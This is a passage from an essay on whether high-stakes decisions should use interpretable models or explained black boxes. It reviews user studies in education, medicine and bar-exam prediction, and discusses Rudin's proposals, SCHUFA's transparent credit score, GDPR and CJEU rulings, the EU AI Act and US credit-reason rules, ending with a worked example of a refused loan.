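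Each participant used one transparent model, either a decision tree or a linear model, and one random forest, with or without SHAP values. All participants also saw a ranking of the features by overall importance. They then had to predict the model's output for one student or house and, for another, name the model's most important feature overall.

Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between transparent models and black boxes on either task, and participants rated the transparent models as more confusing. School workers predicted outputs most accurately for the random forest without SHAP, and real-estate workers for the random forest with SHAP. The decision tree did worst on the second task because many people named the feature at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch, even though the ranking showed otherwise.

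This is good evidence that teachers don't automatically understand a model from seeing its tree diagram, but weaker evidence that people understand a random forest equally well. A teacher can guess that a student who has failed before will fail again without understanding any model, and each participant made only one such prediction per model. Some participants also misread the second question as being about the individual student or house. Neither task required them to find a mistake or make a decision.

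About a third of responses indicated confusion. School workers who weren't confused predicted the model's outputs better when they had more information about it, while those who were confused did best with the black box alone. Training might therefore change the result.

### Explanations in medicine

Studies with doctors test real expertise, though usually with few participants. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They assessed 65 images at each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and an explanation. The model was a prototype network, so the explanation came from the same calculation that produced the prediction.

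The prediction reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3, but this further change could easily be due to chance, or to practice, since the stages came in a fixed order. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its prediction.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which means relying on the model when its estimate is better than the clinician's own and not when it is worse. This rose from 66% to 69%, again not a significant change. But individual clinicians responded very differently to the explanations. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted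 who would improve.

A larger study of brain scans found much the same with saliency maps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 82.5% of scans correctly on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a map as well. Each read 25 scans, so the prediction added about 45 correct readings out of 875 and the map about seven more. This was one of only eight studies (16%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

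Some studies do find a benefit. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes one in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. Outside medicine, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive texts and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. Its comparison with a second task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, showed that the value of explanations depended heavily on what people could already do without them.

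In a survey for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of clinicians agreed that understanding how an AI system produces its outputs increases trust. But in the ultrasound study, explanations did not raise trust in the model, although they slightly raised the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates.

### Detecting discrimination

More trust would not necessarily be better. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicts that everyone will pass.

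The researchers showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar past candidates. All this information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

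People in the third group agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two, and trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people reported a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody in any group worked out the full rule.

Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the model, so the study shows what a misleading display can do but does not test how well SHAP works. No group saw the rule itself, so the study also lacks the comparison that matters most to Rudin. Nearly everyone would probably have noticed the problem if they had read "if the candidate is a Black man, predict failure". A transparent lending model that penalises certain postcodes would be a harder test, because readers would have to know who lives there to notice the problem.

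Professional experience may not be enough to catch discrimination by an AI system. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from a fair one.

### Short tasks and low stakes

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about how a judge or loan officer would use one model for years. Bell and colleagues' participants spent about ten minutes on the survey, and the teachers among them had no connection to the students. The apartment experiments tested only one linear model, with lay participants, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that results might differ with rule lists, experts or another domain.

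Simple models could have an advantage in long-term use, because people would have time to learn where the models fail. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues in which people understood an AI system better when it had fewer irrelevant features, errors that were less random and a simpler decision boundary. The study had only 25 participants, so this evidence is only suggestive.

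Which display counts as successful also depends on the measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers study reliance, lists trust as a common measure. Judged by trust, the most misleading display of the bar-exam model would count as the most successful.

### Engineers and auditors

Defenders of transparency can reply that it mainly helps the people who build and check models, not those who use them case by case. The apartment study itself supports this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the model's weights, where they could see at once that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this fault would have been harder to find in a black box. Participants saw the same bathroom weight and missed its consequences, but they were pricing one apartment after another, while the researchers were looking for a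 way to make the model fail.

An auditor who finds a bad weight in a model can have it changed for everyone, while a loan officer who spots a bad prediction helps one applicant. Power-grid engineers similarly found errors in their data by reading a simple model. Rudin adds that when a black box comes with a separate explanation, engineers must troubleshoot two models instead of one.

The evidence for this reply consists mostly of individual cases. A proper test would give some auditors a faulty model in readable form and others the same model as a black box with explanations, then count the faults each group finds. Correll and colleagues cite research in which even self-described AI experts habitually misread explanations, so expertise alone doesn't make explanations safe. Nicolson and colleagues cite other work in which explanations failed to reveal that a model relied on spurious correlations,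 one of the main faults an auditor would want to find.

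## Whether high-stakes models should have to be interpretable

Auditors may find more faults in a model they can read, but only if its owner discloses it. Lawmakers could therefore require transparent models for high-stakes decisions. They could also require only an explanation, require only good test results, or set different rules for different uses.

### Requiring a transparent model

The case for requiring transparent models rests on Rudin's claims that explanations of black boxes are unreliable and that transparent models can usually predict as accurately as them. After working on many problems in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

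Rudin suggests two policies. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a transparent model performs equally well. Selling a black box in such a case could count as false advertising. The second would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate transparent models are on the same task. The organisation would at least have to try transparent models, and buyers could judge whether the black box was worth having.

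Both policies are milder than her paper's title. Under the ban, a lender could keep using a black box, and explaining it, if it were one percentage point more accurate than any transparent model.

Showing that two models perform equally well is also hard. Suppose they are equally accurate overall but disagree about 10% of applicants. On a test of 1,000 loans, one model would lead by about two percentage points or more by chance in one test out of twenty. With 10,000 loans, that lead shrinks to about 0.6 points. Without a fixed margin, a company could repeat the test until its black box came out ahead. But setting a margin of, say, one point means deciding how much accuracy to give up for transparency, a decision that Rudin's wording leaves out.

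Somebody also has to find the transparent model, and a company that sells black boxes has little reason to look hard. Outsiders might look harder, but they need data. Researchers could compare a short rule list with COMPAS only because ProPublica had published the Broward County records. The reporting duty has a similar weakness, since a company could train a poor decision tree and report that it did badly. Rudin doubts that comparing CART, an algorithm from 1984, with deep learning from 2018 would be a fair test of interpretable models. A regulator could address this problem by keeping a set of test cases and letting anybody submit a model.

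The best objection to the ban is that it could keep useful products off the market. Rudin concedes that too broad a mandate could drive companies out of fields where machine learning might help. She expects radiology to benefit tremendously from automation, but radiology relies on image models, for which transparency is hardest to define.

### Trade secrets, gaming and who would pay

A company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if customers could use three published rules instead. Rudin thinks only policy can overcome this obstacle. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, and expects academics and charitable foundations to be interested. A lump sum would pay for building a model but not for updating it, so a court system would also need a budget to check and refit its risk score every few years.

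Rudin's stronger argument is about who suffers from a model's mistakes. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in a complicated score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. She compares this with the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. Her other example is BreezoMeter, whose proprietary model rated the air as good during the 2018 California wildfires while people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what went wrong. But she admits the company might never have developed the model if it had been forced to publish it.

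The German credit agency SCHUFA shows that secrecy is not always essential to credit scoring. In a dispute that reached the regulator in 2018, it cited trade secrecy when it refused to tell a woman how it weighted the factors in her score. In March 2026 it introduced what it calls the world's first completely transparent score for checking creditworthiness. The new score uses twelve criteria, each worth a number of points (Biallo, 2026). The older method used 250, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?* The law firm PwC Legal writes that consumers can in principle work out their own score.

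SCHUFA could publish its formula without losing its advantage over competitors, because they can't easily copy its data from more than 10,000 companies. The developer of COMPAS has no comparable advantage, since any court can ask defendants the same questions. SCHUFA's change is also incomplete. Its *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?* says that around 25% of companies have switched from its older industry scores, and SCHUFA expects about half of all customers to use the new one by the end of 2026.

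Publication has not satisfied everyone either. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), collected complaints from people whose rating fell although their finances had not changed. One person called the drop neither transparent nor justified. These are complaints rather than a survey, but they point to a limit of publication. People can now see how the new score treats them, but they can't explain the fall without knowing how the old score worked.

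Companies also argue that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness, the only way to raise it is to become a better borrower. This is convincing for a feature such as debt, because paying it off makes default less likely, but less convincing for features that are only correlated with default. For example, SCHUFA's new method counts all credit enquiries within 28 days as one, which PwC Legal says addresses a complaint that people lost points for comparing offers. Anyone who knew about such a penalty could protect their score by accepting the first offer, without becoming any more likely to repay.

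Rudin's reply fails when the people being scored are trying to cheat. A thief who knows which card payment patterns a bank's fraud model blocks can avoid them without becoming more honest.

### Requiring an explanation

Under a weaker duty, the lender could keep its black box but would have to explain each decision. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations, wanted an explanation to help the person affected understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result. A counterfactual can do all this without revealing the model, so it protects most trade secrets.

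The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases the duty on what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to look after their interests when institutions make decisions about them. Someone who knows a lender's rules can plan for the next application, and knowing how the lender applied those rules lets them spot a mistake and hold the lender to account. People often can't avoid banks, employers and courts, so they shouldn't have to depend on those institutions' goodwill for this information.

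Vredenburgh's argument requires more than a counterfactual. "With $5,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" gives an applicant one way to succeed, but it doesn't state the rule or show that the rule is reasonable. It helps least with Wachter and colleagues' second aim, contesting a decision, because the applicant has to argue that the lender was wrong to refuse, and the counterfactual only shows what would have changed the decision.

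The institution can also pick whichever true explanation is hardest to dispute. If applicants have a right to know the rules, a model that nobody can read seems unable to satisfy it, which would again be a reason to require a transparent model. A defender of explanations can answer that most people want to know about their own case and would never read a full model. But someone acting for them, such as a lawyer or a consumer group, might read it.

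### Requiring only tested performance

Medicine offers the strongest case against both duties. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they are still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Evidence that patients got better justified both treatments. London concludes that developers should have to show that a model is accurate, and that hospitals should use it only for tasks on which its accuracy has been shown.

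Relying on a convincing mechanism can even do harm. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent sudden deaths. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs increased deaths.

Durán and Jongsma, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), give this position a philosophical basis. They argue that people are justified in trusting the output of a reliable process even if they can't follow how the process works. Evidence of reliability can come from checks on the software, tests of whether small changes upset the results, a record of past success, and experts' knowledge of the field. They add that a reliable output doesn't settle what a doctor should do, because the patient's wishes still matter.

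Two other papers start from Rudin's distrust of explanations. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam share Rudin's complaint about saliency maps and add that a doctor who sees part of a chest X-ray highlighted will probably assume the model found whatever a doctor would look for there. They recommend thorough testing, including at other hospitals, and would leave explanation methods to developers and auditors. In *Beware Explanations From AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic and colleagues warn that explanations produced afterwards give a false sense of understanding. They want regulators to concentrate on safety and effectiveness, with clinical trials for more medical AI products.

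These papers agree with Rudin that explaining a black box does little to help the person relying on it, but they recommend keeping the black box and testing it better. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an equally good transparent model exists. There is usually an obvious candidate for tables of patient or borrower records, but often not for scans.

The comparison with drugs has a weak point, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while an accuracy test measures only whether predictions match outcomes under whatever treatment the patients received. The pneumonia network did well on such a test despite the misleading asthma pattern. A trial that sent home the patients the network rated low-risk might have revealed the fault, but only through their deaths. Doctors could see the fault beforehand in the additive model.

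Test results also stop being valid when conditions change. Aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital, but a model relies on patient records and equipment that differ between hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. London could fairly reply that a test exposed the problem, and that hospitals should repeat such tests, just as they monitor drugs already on sale.

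Repeated tests come too late for some decisions. Suppose a government lets borrowers postpone payments during a recession and lenders stop recording late payments. The lender who denies anyone with two of three risk facts would then deny only people with both high debt and a short history, a quarter of applicants instead of half. Anyone who could read the rule would foresee this on the first day. A lender that relied on tests would have to wait months or years for enough of the new loans to default to detect the change. Transparent models also fail under new conditions, but people may be able to foresee the failure.

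### Letting the purpose decide

These arguments draw on different uses of models, so one rule may not suit every use. A tumour detector and a bail score can do equal harm, but a biopsy can show within days that the detector was wrong, whereas a judge never learns whether a person kept in jail would have committed an offence if released.

| Use | How mistakes come to light | What this favours |
|---|---|---|
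| Finding tumours in scans | Biopsies and later scans | Testing in each hospital |
| Blocking fraudulent card payments | The customer confirms the payment | Testing, with the model kept secret |
| Granting loans | Repayments, but only on loans the bank made | Specific reasons, and a transparent model if it costs little accuracy |
| Setting bail | New arrests, but only of people released | A published, transparent model |

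Rudin partly accepts this approach, because she treats interpretability as specific to each field and limits her ban to certain decisions. It also fits London's argument, which is about medicine, and Vredenburgh's, which is about institutions that apply rules to people.

The main difficulty is that the company that wants to use a model often decides what purpose it serves and how much is at stake. A model can also have several purposes. The new SCHUFA score goes to banks, telecoms companies and online shops, so a mortgage and a phone contract may depend on the same score.

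### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not require transparent models. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

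Rudin complained in 2019 that nobody knew whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since settled part of this question in two rulings.

The woman who asked SCHUFA about her score had been refused a loan. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. On that view, nobody owed her an explanation, since SCHUFA hadn't made the decision and the bank didn't know how the score worked. The CJEU (2023) closed this gap by ruling that calculating a score is an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in whether a bank lends. The German court had found that banks almost always refused applicants whose score was too low.

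The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case of 2025 began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed her credit, told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent suggested her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

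The CJEU instead required companies to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a short and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, but a model's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. A national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how it used them.

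A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The ruling therefore rejected an Austrian provision under which trade secrets generally overrode the right of access.

The words "actually applied" mean that the GDPR requires a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one from a surrogate that relies on different features from the original model. A lender could probably use a black box and still comply if it gave counterfactuals that it had checked on the model itself. A lender with a transparent model would still have to explain it clearly, though little more than a sentence might be enough for a short table of points.

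The duty has a large gap because it covers only decisions that are solely automated. A lender can avoid it by having a loan officer genuinely reconsider each case. The rules may also change, since a draft regulation that would amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. Kowalski reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's classification doesn't depend on whether a human takes part in the decision.

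Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it, which the Act calls deployers, to interpret its output and use it properly. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. This doesn't require a transparent model in Rudin's sense, so a bank could receive a black box with good documentation and a tool that explains its outputs.

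*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people seriously affected by a deployer's decision that relies on a high-risk system the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That sounds closer to a statement of reasons than to an account of the model's computation. No ruling like *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* yet shows how faithful the explanation has to be. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most for decisions in which a person takes part.

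The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, mainly because technical standards were late. It did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk also start in December 2027, so until then a lender can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

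The Act applies to systems already in use on the starting date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that starts using a scoring model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might therefore never owe an applicant an explanation under Article 86. This gives banks a reason to keep old models, even bad ones.

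### American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons if they ask. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

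American law therefore requires only that lenders give true reasons. A lender would break this rule if it explained its model with a surrogate based on postcodes when the model never used postcodes.

For a points system, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the reasons. This is simple for a scoring system or an additive model. A black box has no separate points to compare, so the lender has to estimate each factor's share with a method such as SHAP, and another method might produce different reasons.

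In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for these rules, said in Circular 2022-03 that lenders could not use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists it among the 67 withdrawn documents, along with a 2023 circular that warned lenders against ticking boxes on a sample form that didn't match the real reasons.

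The withdrawal changed neither the Act nor the regulation. *Consumer Financial Protection Act*, from NCLC, a centre for consumer lawyers, notes that the bureau didn't question the content of any of the documents and withdrew them because of a general policy against issuing guidance. Lenders still have to give true reasons, but the regulator no longer tells them that a model may be too complicated to use.

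### One refused loan

Suppose a bank gives applicants up to 30 points each for low debt, a good payment record and a long credit history, and lends to anyone with at least 60. A woman scores 12, 10 and 20, a total of 42, and the bank turns her down. Her payment score is low because the bank put a late payment by someone with the same name on her record. Without this mistake she would have 30 points for her payment record and 62 in total, enough for the loan.

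If the bank has to publish its model, she can see that she got only 10 of the 30 points for her payment record. She has never paid late, so she disputes the entry. A consumer group could also object to the 30 points for a long history, which young people and recent immigrants can't earn. But if the bank gave up a more accurate black box to use this table, it may now refuse some other applicants who would have repaid.

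Now suppose the bank hides the same calculation inside a black box and only has to explain its decision. It could tell her that she would have got the loan if she had no debt, because 30 + 10 + 20 = 60. That explanation is faithful to the calculation, but she might spend two years paying off her debt without ever hearing about the late payment.

An American notice would help her more, although it contains less information. If applicants who barely pass score an average of 20 points for debt, 25 for payments and 15 for history, she is 8 points short on debt and 15 on payments. The notice would list her payment record first, so she would know where to look. In Europe, she could also use Article 15 to request the data the bank holds about her, a right that doesn't depend on the explanation.

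If the law required only that models perform well in tests, the bank could show a regulator that its model predicts defaults accurately. The test would never reveal the mistake, because the bank didn't lend to her and so has no repayment record to compare with its prediction. She would get no reasons for the refusal, and would find the false entry only if she thought to ask for her records.

If the rules depended on the purpose, the bank might have to give her the full table for a mortgage and nothing for a small overdraft. But the false late payment would count against her in both applications. If she applied for the overdraft first, an explanation could lead her to correct the record before she needed the mortgage.
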